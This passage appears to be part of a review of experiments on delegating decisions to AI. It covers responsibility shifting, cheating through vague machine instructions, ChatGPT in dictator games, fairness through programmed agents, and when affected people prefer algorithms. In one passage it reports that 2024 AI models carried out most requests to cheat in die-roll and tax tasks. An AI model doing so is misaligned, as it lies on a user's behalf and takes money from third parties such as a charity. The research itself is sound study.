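In the first study, participants who delegated explained why in their own words. Some gave more than one reason.

| Reason | Delegated to an AI (68 people) | Delegated to a person (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate would decide better | 44% | 4% |
| The decision was difficult or they had no clear preference | 32% | 52% |
| They wanted to hand over responsibility | 19% | 44% |
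| They had too little information | 10% | 19% |

If their stated reasons are taken at face value, about the same small number of people wanted to hand over responsibility to the AI as to a person. Of the 400 people who could delegate to the AI, 13 cited responsibility, as did 12 of the 400 who could delegate to a person. Thirty people thought the AI would decide better, compared with one who thought the person would. The percentage citing responsibility was much lower among those who chose the AI because the AI also attracted people who trusted it.

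In the second study, participants ticked reasons from a list, and the contrast was much weaker. People who delegated to the AI still chose "better decision" more often than people who delegated to a person, but the two groups cited responsibility about as often. Participants were more likely to tick responsibility when the decision was hypothetical. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people admit to this motive more readily when the choice has no real consequences.

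Hüholt and Szech think that many people want to avoid the choice and adjust their opinion of AI until delegating looks sensible. They compare this to moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty about a choice that lets a person act selfishly and still think well of themselves. Participants had no money to gain, so the selfish benefit here is relief. They also knew nothing about how the AI would decide, which left them free to assume that it would decide well. If Hüholt and Szech are right, the stated reasons are weak evidence of why people delegate, because someone who has persuaded themselves that the AI will decide well will honestly write "better decision".

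Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI, a neural network, on the choices of participants who decided for themselves. It therefore imitated the same kind of people as the human delegate. Participants who expected the AI to decide better had no way of knowing this, so their confidence must have come from their general impression of AI or from wanting it to be the better choice.

The best evidence for this kind of self-justification comes from ratings of AI's ability to make moral decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. All participants gave these ratings, including those who could delegate only to a person.

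| Available delegate | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| Person | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Participants were randomly assigned to groups, so the groups should have started with about the same opinion of AI. Real stakes raised the ratings only among people who could delegate to an AI. Existing trust in AI can't explain that pattern. These participants also rated AI slightly more capable of feeling when the donation was real (1.83 against 1.70), but no more capable of thinking and planning. A real donation is hardly evidence that software feels compassion, so the change looks more like wishful thinking.

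But the shift in ability ratings is small, less than a fifth of a point, and the average stayed below the midpoint of the scale. People who delegated to the AI rated its ability at 3.50 on average, compared with 2.42 among those who kept the decision. Across all groups, real stakes had the strongest effect on agreement with the general statement that AI can make good moral decisions. The effect was weakest for the statement that an AI could decide better than the participant, which someone looking for an excuse would need most.

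Participants also gave these ratings after choosing whether to delegate. Some may have delegated for another reason and then raised their opinion of AI to justify the choice. Or people may have thought harder about what an AI could do because the decision was real, and some may have sincerely changed their minds.

People can also delegate because they sincerely trust the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examined tasks with checkable answers, including grammar and questions about images. Participants who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to let it decide. Avoiding guilt probably doesn't explain this, since people have little reason to feel guilty about a grammar question. Someone choosing between the two charities might likewise think that an AI knows more about malaria and vitamin deficiency than they do.

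Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Researchers could ask for people's opinion of AI before mentioning that they can delegate, and again afterwards. Sincere trust should be there from the start.
- They could pay people for accurate beliefs about something checkable, such as how often the AI picks the same charity as a panel of aid experts. A payment should shrink a belief that people hold for convenience, and leave a sincere one alone.
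- They could let people read how the AI works before choosing. Someone who wants a better decision has a reason to look, and someone who wants an excuse has a reason not to.

Simply telling everyone that the AI copies other participants would be less useful. Delegation would probably fall, but both explanations predict that.

Hüholt (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, has come closest to the test with optional information. In two experiments with 393 and 492 participants, people saw an AI make either a neutral decision or a moral one modelled on the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. They could then open an explanation of the decision. On average, people were quite willing to read it. Those who were more motivated to protect their existing attitudes opened it less, especially when the AI's decision conflicted with their own judgement.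 People who avoid information about an AI's moral choices therefore seem to be a minority. None of the participants had delegated the decision, so the experiments don't show whether delegators avoid explanations more than others.

On the present evidence, both explanations are probably right about some people. The AI was 5 points more popular than a person even when the donation was hypothetical and people had little to feel guilty about, which suggests that trust matters. The ratings suggest that real responsibility leads some people to trust the AI a bit more than they otherwise would.

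### Layoffs

Freisinger and Schneider's layoff study, published in full in 2024, asked participants to imagine choosing whom to dismiss when a company closes a site. Some imagined that the decision was their own responsibility, and others imagined standing in for a sick colleague. About 58.5 percent of those with their own responsibility were willing to delegate the decision to an AI, compared with 49.3 percent of the stand-ins, according to stol.it's German-language news report *Forscherin ortet noch viel Lernbedarf bei KI-Nutzung*.

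Both rates are far above those in the charity experiment, but the two studies are hard to compare. In this one, nobody would really lose a job, participants knew that the AI's training was meant to produce rationally optimal decisions, and they could not delegate to a human instead. Hüholt and Szech report that, in follow-up interviews, the main reason for delegating was relief from responsibility. This is more direct evidence of responsibility shifting than the reasons people gave in the charity experiment.

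The lower rate among stand-ins doesn't contradict Steffel and her co-authors' finding that people delegate more when choosing for others. Both groups in the layoff study were deciding what happened to other people, but they differed in whether the responsibility was theirs or a colleague's. FHV's *Are we delegating responsibility to AI?* (2026), a summary from Schneider's university, attributes the stand-ins' restraint to their sense of responsibility towards third parties. They may also have felt they would have to answer to the colleague whatever the AI did. Participants in the hotel experiments likewise avoided delegating when they would still be officially responsible.

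In a second experiment, Freisinger and Schneider asked people to imagine being affected by the layoffs and say whether they would accept the decision. According to stol.it, 36 percent accepted decisions by the AI, and some interviewees considered it fair and better at handling large amounts of data. But 56 percent rejected its decisions in the interviews as "heartless", and participants complained that an AI cannot take responsibility for the consequences, which they expected a human decider to do personally.

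People affected by the layoffs had no general preference for a human decider. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary of the study, they did prefer a human when deciders were acting on their own responsibility, yet deciders were most willing to leave the layoffs to an AI in that same situation.

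## Whether acting through an AI makes people more selfish or more fair

Unlike the manager with the $900, a founder who divides a $9,000 bonus pool that includes her own share could gain money as well as relief by handing the job to an AI agent. She may be too embarrassed to write down $6,000 for herself but comfortable telling the agent to "reward the people who drove this year's results", even if she expects to get the same $6,000. Writing instructions could instead make her think about what everyone deserves and take less than she would have by hand. Researchers have found both effects.

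### Moral wiggle room

People often share money when the alternative is to be openly selfish, and share less when they have an excuse. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), Dana, Weber and Kuang had dictators choose between taking $6 and leaving a recipient $1, or taking $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In another version, dictators still chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but didn't know which choice was better for the recipient. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Many never clicked, and when the hidden amounts matched those in the first version, fewer than half chose the equal split. Someone who took the $6 without looking could still think that the recipient might be getting $5.

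A human delegate can provide a similar excuse. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let principals in a dictator game choose a delegate to decide how much to give. Principals tended to choose the delegates who gave least, and recipients received less than when principals set the amount themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Gawn and Innes in which just adding the option to delegate made dictators less generous. Some who would have shared the money if they had to decide themselves left the decision to someone else, who might keep it for them.

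### A dictator game with ChatGPT

Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether an AI can serve the same purpose. When participants in their $10 dictator game accepted the extra time needed to involve ChatGPT, the chatbot carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed for payment. In a control condition, a simple computer program replaced ChatGPT and the rest of the procedure stayed the same. The program put just as much distance between the two people, so the comparison was meant to isolate the effect of seeing the AI as something that can take on responsibility.

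About 35 percent of participants involved ChatGPT, and they transferred significantly less money to the recipient. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that acting through the AI made it less uncomfortable to be selfish.

Participants chose whether to involve ChatGPT, but a lower average among those who did is hard to explain by their being stingier to begin with. Tontrup and Sprigman found that prosocial people, who would normally give more, were significantly more likely to involve it. Suppose that prosocial people normally give $4 and others $1, and that 60 percent of those who involve ChatGPT are prosocial, compared with 40 percent of the rest. If ChatGPT made no difference, those who involved it would give $2.80 on average and the rest $2.20.

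It could still reflect what they had decided to do that day. A normally generous person who has already decided to keep most of the $10 has the most use for an excuse. In that case, ChatGPT would make her feel better about a selfish choice without having caused it.

Tontrup and Sprigman also found that people turned to the AI more often if they held it more responsible for the transfer. Responsibility shifting predicts this, but the choice may partly cause the belief. Hüholt and Szech's participants likewise thought better of AI's moral abilities when they could hand it a real decision.

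### How vague instructions affect cheating

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied what people ask a machine to do when they can profit from cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned 1 cent for every point reported. Honest reports would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time would earn 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to leave the reporting to a machine, which they instructed in one of three ways.

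| Who reported the rolls | What participants specified | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten numbers | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | One of three datasets: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | One of seven settings on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

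In a second experiment, participants with access to a machine could choose whether to use it. Those who did were about as honest as the people in the first experiment, who had no choice. The pattern therefore can't be due to dishonest people choosing to use the machine.

Köbis and colleagues think the explanation is that people want the money but don't want to see themselves as dishonest. To earn 60 cents by writing rules, a participant has to state that the machine should report a six when the die shows a one. She can instead turn the dial to "profit" and leave the machine to work out how, which allows the same lie without her having to spell it out. Honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who wrote explicit rules, a drop the researchers had not predicted, so vagueness can't be the full explanation.

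The 15 percent figure exaggerates the dial's effect because only one of the seven settings makes the machine report every roll accurately, so someone who picked a setting at random would count as dishonest six times out of seven. But participants weren't picking at random. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the people who cheated with the dial cheated as much as possible, whereas random choice would put only one in six of them at that setting. The main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of counting honest participants.

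Vaguer instructions changed what people asked the machine to do but, contrary to the researchers' expectation, did not make people more likely to delegate. About half delegated whichever interface they had. In later experiments, participants both did the task themselves and wrote instructions for agents. Afterwards, 74 percent said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated as much as possible. If people delegated mainly as cover for cheating, those cheaters should have preferred to delegate.

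Those later experiments also compared AI agents with human ones. Participants wrote instructions for both in their own words, and about a quarter of the instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, which was close to the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from the AI than from a person. In a version about tax, participants reported income they had earned by sorting numbers, and 35 percent of the amount they declared went to the Red Cross. They intended to declare 82.9 percent of their income through an AI and 85.0 percent through a person, a small but significant difference. The agents' behavior differed much more. AI models available in 2024 carried out about 95 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die task and 60 percent in the tax task, while human agents carried out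 25 to 40 percent.

### Not knowing, or not having to call it cheating

A participant with a dial doesn't know exactly what the machine will report, much as Dana, Weber and Kuang's dictators didn't know what the recipient would get. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether this uncertainty makes cheating easier. All 788 participants used the dial, and some also saw a table showing what the machine would report at each setting. Separately, the researchers changed the labels for some participants from "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating".

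The table did not reduce cheating. On a scale where 7 is the most dishonest, the average setting was 4.28 with the table and 4.09 without it. Participants did pay attention to the table, since they tried out more than twice as many settings when they had it and predicted the machine's reports more accurately. The new labels had a much larger effect, lowering the average setting from 4.80 to 3.56. The share of people who chose full honesty rose from 11 to 30 percent, and the share who chose maximum cheating fell from 31 to 20 percent.

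People will ask for dishonest reports even when they can see that they are doing so, as long as nobody calls it cheating. One explanation is that calling it cheating makes it harder for them to think well of themselves. Another is that the label changes what they believe the rules are. A researcher who puts "maximize profit" on a dial seems to be offering it as a legitimate option, and participants did rate high settings as more permissible under that label. They also reported little guilt whatever the label, so some of those who turned the dial towards profit may not have felt guilty in the first place.

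These experiments are an imperfect guide to the founder's decision because they mainly test honesty rather than generosity. A die roll has a correct answer, so reporting a two as a six is a lie, but only the research budget loses money. A dictator who keeps all $10 hasn't lied to anyone, but leaves another person with nothing. Many people are honest but stingy, or generous but willing to lie. The tax experiment is closer to dividing money because cheating takes money from a charity, but it too has a correct answer.

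### When programming an agent makes people fairer

de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, had people bargain either directly or through a computer agent. The agents had almost no discretion. Participants told them what to offer, which offers to accept or how to respond to examples from a negotiation, and the researchers compared these instructions with what other participants did in person.

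The first experiment had 197 proposers, each with 20 tickets for a $30 lottery. They made one offer in the ultimatum game and one in the impunity game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the rest. A second experiment gave 198 responders an offer of only 2 or 3 tickets. In a later experiment, 96 people played a mobile phone seller negotiating with a buyer who barely made concessions.

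| Behaviour | Directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Accepted an offer of 2 or 3 tickets | 62% | 39% |
| Reached a deal with the tough buyer | 44% | 23% |
| Seller's final demand, out of 760 points | 307 | 484 |

de Melo and colleagues interpret all of these differences as greater concern for fairness. Only the offers measure generosity, however. They rose by less than one ticket, the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and proposers who used an agent still kept almost 13 of the 20 tickets. The other results show how people respond when somebody treats them badly. A responder who turns down 2 tickets in the ultimatum game is enforcing a norm at her own expense. A seller who holds out for 484 points is also asking for more for herself, and because far fewer negotiations ended in a deal, more of these sellers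 went home with nothing. "Tougher" would describe them as well as "fairer".

Proposers also offered less when the other player was using an agent (6.34 tickets, compared with 7.27 for someone playing in person). This loss is about as large as the gain when proposers use agents, so if the two effects add up, recipients would be no better off once everyone bargains through agents.

A further experiment with 300 responders shows that deciding in advance may lead people to reject more poor offers even without an agent. Responders who programmed an agent accepted poor offers 45 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who stated in advance, without an agent, which offers they would accept, and 60 percent for those who responded to the actual offer. De Melo and colleagues argue that people who have to decide about every possible offer look for a consistent rule and can use fairness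 as that rule, while someone who has just been offered 2 tickets considers whether 2 tickets are better than none.

The same three researchers later found a similar effect in a dilemma involving self-driving cars. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), people cooperated more when programming their cars than when driving themselves, apparently because the immediate reward for being selfish was less prominent. The study had 1,225 participants, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019). In the same piece, Gratch said the team had expected the opposite because earlier research suggested that acting through a human representative makes people more selfish.

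Other programming experiments have had different results. De Melo and colleagues cite a negotiation study by Grosz and colleagues in which people were more demanding when they acted through an agent. They also cite a game of trust and revenge in which agents made people no more trusting and slightly more vengeful. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people who had interacted with an artificial agent often changed their minds, sometimes dramatically, about which negotiating tactics were acceptable.

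### The collective risk dilemma

Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied a game in which six players start with 40 units of money each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, everyone keeps whatever they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90 percent chance that everyone loses everything.

If the six players split the contributions evenly, each gives 2 units per round and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10 percent chance of keeping 40 units, worth 4 on average. Players are tempted to let the others pay, because if one player contributes nothing and the other five contribute 24 units each, the group still reaches 120, and the player who paid nothing keeps 40 units while the others keep 16.

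When people played for themselves, 8 of 12 groups reached the target. When each player instead chose one of five ready-made agents to play all ten rounds, 13 of 15 groups did. When players set up an agent by choosing how it would respond to others' contributions, 7 of 8 groups did. In total, 20 of the 23 agent groups succeeded. With so few groups, a difference at least this large between agent and human groups would arise by chance about one time in five. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, only five of ten human groups succeeded at the same level of risk, which makes a real improvement somewhat more plausible.

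Agents might help partly because they act as what Fernández Domingos and colleagues call commitment devices. Once the game starts, their owners can't give in to temptation or stop contributing out of anger at players who don't. Many owners also planned for other people's selfishness. Of the 48 agents that players set up themselves, 41 percent compensated by contributing when the others had put in too little. Another 31 percent contributed 2 units every round, and only 8 percent never contributed.

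These choices are cooperative but not necessarily generous. Players with 40 units at stake and a 90 percent risk of losing them have a selfish reason to make sure the group reaches the target. We also can't tell from this result whether a person would use an agent to give money to someone who can do nothing in return, as in the dictator game.

More groups succeeded with agents, but the players' earnings were also more unequal. An agent that compensates for other players' low contributions can be enough to cause this. Someone playing in person might notice in the third round that another player has contributed nothing, and cut back in protest. A compensating agent contributes more instead, so its owner ends up with less money than the player who gave nothing. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that these unequal gains may explain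 why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

Participants may also have underrated the agents. They wrongly believed that artificial agents contributed less than people. Of the 16 groups that mixed people with agents taken from successful groups, 11 reached the target, about the same rate as all-human groups.

### Why the results differ

Deciding in advance seems to explain the results of de Melo and colleagues, but it can't explain why the die-roll participants who wrote rules became less honest, since they also decided in advance what to do in every possible case. Part of the reason may be that 95 percent of people were honest when they reported for themselves, so they could hardly become more honest, while proposers who offered 6 tickets out of 20 could become more or less generous. Delegating also meant that participants didn't have to tell each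 lie themselves, whereas a bargainer who makes a low offer isn't lying, with or without an agent.

How precisely people have to instruct the agent probably matters more. In the bargaining experiments, participants had to name the number of tickets or say which offers they would accept. In the collective risk dilemma, they chose how their agents would contribute. Cheating increased most when people only had to name a goal. If this carries over to dividing money, the founder will take less if she has to enter an amount for every employee than if she can tell the same kind of agent to "reward results", because entering the amounts makes her write down her own share.

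Showing her the amounts before the agent pays them might help less than hoped. Engelmann and colleagues' participants could see what the machine would do and asked it to cheat anyway. But the experiment had no victim whom participants could picture, and a founder who sees that her own bonus is six times Ben's may react differently. How much she feels the result is her doing may also matter. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), people made choices that were used to train an algorithm. They chose more selfishly when the algorithm also learned from other people's choices, which gave each person less influence on it.

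The most direct comparison of these settings so far comes from Terrucha, who worked on the collective risk experiments, and Köbis, who worked on the die rolls. *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026), a report from their German research centre, RC Trust, describes a series of experiments planned for 3,200 people. Participants play four games and either decide for themselves, have to use an AI agent, or choose between the two. They control the agent with rules, a goal, training data or a written prompt, depending on the type of agent.

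In the first results, acting through an AI made people more generous in the dictator game. It made them less cooperative in the other three games, where what a player earns also depends on the other player's choice:

- In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate.
- In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if the other player also cooperates, and is risky otherwise.
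- In the snowdrift game, each player would rather leave the work to the other, but would sooner do it alone than have nobody do it.

These results go against the simple idea that agents make people selfish with money and cooperative in groups. The dictator game result is the reverse of what Tontrup and Sprigman found. This may be because Terrucha and Köbis's participants controlled exactly how their agents behaved, which made the task more like programming an agent in advance. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants used a chatbot that dealt with the recipient for them, so they could more easily see it as sharing the responsibility. In the other three games, people may have cooperated less because they expected less cooperation in return. That would fit the mistaken belief about agents in the collective risk dilemma, but not the higher contributions people programmed there. The first results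 don't include effect sizes and don't settle the matter.

In all four games, participants with their own money at stake were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more, and less likely if they had earned more by playing for themselves. RC Trust concludes that delegation does not depend only on a fixed liking or dislike of AI. Most participants in the die-roll experiments preferred to do the task themselves, but even the most dishonest machine could have earned them only about 25 cents more than honest reporting.

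## When people affected by an allocation want an AI to make it

Anna, Ben and Carl may care a lot whether their manager divides the $900 herself or leaves it to an AI agent. Researchers have found opposite preferences among people affected by such decisions. In one experiment, most participants wanted an algorithm to divide money they had earned. In another, three-quarters wanted a person to decide whether they got a job.

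### Money from luck, effort and talent

Chugunova and Luhan designed their experiment so that participants could reasonably disagree about what was fair. Each participant earned tokens through three tasks, which stood for luck, effort and talent. A coin toss paid 100 tokens or nothing, counting the zeros in two grids of digits against the clock paid up to 200, and solving a puzzle from an intelligence test paid 100. At the end, the tokens from each task turned into cash at a separate rate of between 1 and 6 cents. Nobody knew the rates in advance, so participants had a reason to care about all three kinds of token.

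The researchers then paired participants, showed them what both had earned from each task, and asked each who should redistribute the tokens. If the two agreed, their choice took effect. Otherwise, the researchers picked one of the two choices at random.

The human decision-maker was an anonymous participant who earned a fixed €10 and was told only to "make a fair decision". The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people in the UK and Germany. When one player had earned 100 tokens from effort and the other none, 76 percent of respondents left the tokens where they were and 22 percent split them equally, so the algorithm chose each of these outcomes with the same probability. Participants knew only that the algorithm would work out a fair distribution from the answers of several hundred people who had read about the same tasks.

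Suppose Mia earned 100 tokens from effort and 100 from talent, while Tom earned 100 from the coin toss. Chugunova and Luhan consider four fairness principles, which, as usually defined, differ in what people may keep. A libertarian lets everyone keep whatever they earned. A meritocrat lets people keep what they earned through effort and talent, but shares out what came from luck. A choice egalitarian lets people keep only what they earned through effort, since nobody chooses their talents. An egalitarian splits everything equally.

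| Principle | Luck (Mia/Tom) | Effort | Talent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 0/100 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 200/100 |
| Meritocratic | 50/50 | 100/0 | 100/0 | 250/50 |
| Choice egalitarian | 50/50 | 100/0 | 50/50 | 200/100 |
| Egalitarian | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 150/150 |

Two of these divisions have the same totals but could be worth quite different amounts of money if talent tokens turn out to pay 6 cents and luck tokens 1 cent.

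Suppose someone lets Tom keep his coin-toss winnings and Mia keep her talent tokens, but splits the tokens Mia earned from effort between them. Both end up with 150, as they would under the egalitarian rule, but the division fits none of the four principles because it rewards luck and talent while taking away half of what Mia earned from effort.

### What people chose and how they rated it

In this experiment, 192 people each chose a decision-maker six times, with different partners. They picked the algorithm in 733 of 1,152 choices, or 64 percent. The article's introduction says more than 64 percent of participants did so, but its results table reports shares of choices, 63.3 percent in one version of the experiment and 63.9 percent in the other. The journal, Public Choice (2025), has since published a correction, so anyone reusing the article's exact figures should check them against the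 correction.

The statistical test treats the 1,152 choices as independent, but they are not, because each person made six of them. Even if everyone had made the same choice six times, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 70 percent. It is therefore safe to conclude that the algorithm had majority support among these participants. Nearly all of them were students, and the average age was 26.

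After the last round, participants saw how the decision-makers had divided the tokens and rated each division for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales. Human decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher on both when the researchers controlled for how the tokens were divided. This small advantage shrank to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness in an analysis that also included people who had no say in who decided, and neither difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

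Participants' fairness ratings depended more on the division itself than on who had made it. Ratings fell by 0.90 points when participants ended up with fewer tokens and by 1.38 when the division fitted no principle. How far the division was from a participant's own idea of fairness had no detectable effect. An egalitarian may accept a meritocrat's decision to take half his winnings, but he is likely to resent a division that follows no rule.

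The algorithm produced such divisions in 13 percent of its decisions, compared with 3 percent for humans, because it drew from the survey separately for luck, effort and talent. Each part of a division copied a view that some respondents held, but the combination could be one that hardly anyone would defend.

Chugunova and Luhan's estimates suggest that a more consistent algorithm would close only part of the gap with humans, although they think it would probably overcome the drop in satisfaction. Humans have a fairness advantage of 0.24 points for identical decisions, plus about 0.14 because they make fewer inconsistent ones (10 percentage points × 1.38), for a total of 0.38. An algorithm that was never inconsistent would reduce this to about 0.20.

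### Impartiality

An obvious reason to prefer an algorithm is that it has no friends to favour. Chugunova and Luhan tested this by asking everyone, including the human decision-makers, which of two paintings they preferred. In one version of the experiment, the players and the decision-maker could see one another's answers. Even a shared taste this trivial can lead people to favour their own group.

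Whose taste the human shared made no difference to whether participants chose the human or the algorithm. They chose the algorithm 63.4 percent of the time when the human shared only the participant's taste, 64.6 percent when the human shared only the partner's, and 63.3 percent when nobody saw the answers.

People may still care about bias. A stranger who likes the other painting poses little threat, and the human decision-makers showed no sign of favouritism. Participants rated divisions about a third of a point lower when the answers were visible, which shows they noticed that bias was possible. Chugunova and Luhan also cite an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues in which people became more willing to have a hiring algorithm once it no longer used information about gender.

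Stronger bias has a larger effect. In a hypothetical hiring experiment, 119 people compared a company where an experienced human resources manager would judge their application with one where an AI would. They considered the AI more impartial, by 4.2 points on a scale from −10 to 10, yet 77 percent preferred the manager. Of those who chose the AI, 93 percent gave its relative lack of bias as a reason.

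A follow-up study added explicit prejudice to the choice. For decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans, 369 people chose between a program that ignored demographic characteristics and a person who took them into account.

| The person's bias | Chose the person | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the participant's favour | 63% | 37% |
| Against the participant | 19% | 81% |
| Direction unknown | 37% | 63% |

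These scenarios compare a known bigot with a program that is impartial by definition, so they show dislike of a biased judge more than a liking for algorithms. A third experiment used a milder cue, asking 318 participants to imagine applying for a job after years in retail, with people in their profession either respecting them or looking down on them. The share who wanted an AI to interview them was 19 percent when they were respected and 41 percent when they were looked down on, so most chose the manager in both cases.

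The same gap between seeing an AI as impartial and accepting its decisions appears in healthcare. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024) asked 771 UK residents about decisions on patients' places in waiting lists. Half rated hospital staff and half rated an autonomous computer program, on five-point scales. Participants rated the program higher than staff for avoiding bias (by 0.56 points) and errors (by 0.90), but they found its decisions less acceptable (2.93, compared with 3.95 for staff). Those who considered the program especially unbiased were not noticeably more willing to accept it.

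Impartiality counted for much more when people had evidence of it. In a later study by Rolison and colleagues, 300 people judged whether centres run by either staff or computer programs should manage waiting lists. An independent panel had supposedly given each centre between one and five stars for avoiding bias, avoiding errors, flexible thinking and communication, and emotional experience. Staff still had an advantage of 0.31 points on the five-point scale. Each extra star for avoiding bias added the same amount, more than a star for any other quality except avoiding errors. A program with one more star for avoiding bias than a human-run centre would therefore score about as well, on average.

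Participants in that study had little information besides the stars, which probably made the stars more influential. Still, the contrast with the earlier ratings is plausible. A vague belief that computers are impartial does little to make people accept a computer's decision, but an independent check or a concrete reason to fear the human decision-maker can change their minds.

### Discretion

Some people want a decision-maker who can set a rule aside when it doesn't suit their case. A laboratory experiment from early 2020 distinguished this wish from a general preference for humans. Pairs of workers spent eight minutes positioning sliders on a screen, and each earned 10 cents for every slider they got right. The computer then doubled one worker's earnings at random and put the pair's money into a common pot. For example, if one worker got 20 sliders right and had their earnings doubled,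 and the other got 5 right, the pot held €4.50.

Beforehand, other participants had each proposed one of six rules for dividing such pots, and the computer had drawn one of the proposals. The workers didn't know which rule it had drawn, but they could pay 10 cents to choose whether a human or the computer would apply it. The human could look at what each worker had earned and switch to a different rule, while the computer would apply the drawn rule unchanged. Of the 60 workers, 55 percent paid for the human, 18 percent paid for the computer and 27 percent kept their 10 cents.

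In a second version, the human decider lost a €10 fee for changing the rule. Only 14 percent of 58 workers now paid for the human and 19 percent for the computer, while 67 percent expressed no preference. A person still made the decision, but with almost no freedom, and the number of workers who paid for a person fell from 33 to 8. The groups were small, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

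Deciders rarely used the discretion that workers had paid for. Of the 20 deciders who could change the rule freely, only four did, and all four went back to the rule they had proposed at the start, before they knew anything about the workers. They applied their own principle and showed no sign of tailoring the division to each pair of workers.

Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants turned down a human who was free to divide the tokens in any way the experiment allowed, so a desire for discretion alone doesn't explain people's choices. One difference is that the slider computer applied a randomly drawn rule regardless of what the two workers had done, while Chugunova and Luhan's algorithm treated luck, effort and talent differently and relied on hundreds of people's views about exactly those tasks. Perhaps people want a decision-maker that takes account of their circumstances, and will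 accept an algorithm if it seems to do that.

The waiting-list ratings support the same conclusion. Rolison and colleagues measured four qualities, and only one predicted acceptance of the computer program. They call it the agentic quality, and it combines flexibility, attention to subtle details and the ability to talk things through. Each extra point on this quality was associated with 0.32 points more acceptance. They also describe an experiment by Longoni and colleagues in which people who considered themselves different from others were more resistant to a medical assessment by computer. Resistance was lower when the assessment was for an average person.

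An AI agent that can read Carl's account of how he got the equipment and adjust his bonus accordingly has some of the flexibility that the slider workers paid for. None of these experiments offered participants such an agent, so it is unclear whether they would have accepted its judgement as a substitute. They might also want someone who can overturn its decision.

### Comprehensibility

Another common explanation is that people reject algorithms because they can't see how the algorithms work. Understanding an algorithm's procedure is different from understanding its result.

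Understanding the procedure seems to matter less than one would expect. Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose an algorithm they knew very little about. Few workers wanted the computer in the slider experiment, which only applied a fixed rule, although they would not learn what the rule was until the end.

In *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*, Johnson and Zhang (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US parents about how a school should allocate scarce tutoring. The options were an algorithm that predicts which students are at risk of outcomes such as repeating a year, a counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, fixed administrative rules and a lottery. Parents rated the algorithm fairer than the other methods, especially the lottery, even though no method was easier to understand than the lottery. In explaining their ratings, parents wrote about how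 well a method would find the students who needed help most and what kind of knowledge of the student it used.

Information about an algorithm can still make people more willing to accept it. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked representative samples in six countries to choose between human and algorithmic decision-makers in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority preferred humans in every country. A short description of the data behind the algorithm reduced that majority by 11 percentage points, while a short description of the human's expertise increased it by only 3. When people received both descriptions, the majority was 8 points smaller than when they received neither. The information may not have helped people understand the algorithm, since learning that it uses a lot of data may simply make them think it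 is more competent.

Participants in the redistribution experiment cared whether they could make sense of the result. Their written comments showed that they knew people had different ideas of fairness, and they tolerated a division as long as it consistently followed one of them. For example, Mia might disagree with a rule that shares out whatever people earned through talent, but she can understand it. If she keeps her talent tokens but loses half her effort tokens, while Tom keeps all his winnings from a coin toss, she can't tell what idea of fairness the division follows. Chugunova and Luhan found no difference in how people reacted to such inconsistent divisions from a human and from an algorithm, but humans made so few of them that the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

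Ben may care more about getting a bonus for a reason he can recognise than about a technical account of the agent. The agent could give such a reason by stating how much weight it put on hours, ideas and equipment, but that would help only if it had used those weights for all three people.

### Self-interest

People may also choose whichever decision-maker they expect to give them more. In the first hiring experiment, participants thought they had a better chance with the human manager, by 2.7 points on a scale from −10 to 10. One complained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm". In the follow-up, most people kept the human when the human was biased in their favour.

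But 37 percent of them gave up that advantage and chose the impartial program. This was easy to do because the scenario was hypothetical and no real job was at stake. In the painting experiment, which involved real money and a much weaker bias, people whom the human might favour were no more likely to choose the human than people whom the human might disfavour.

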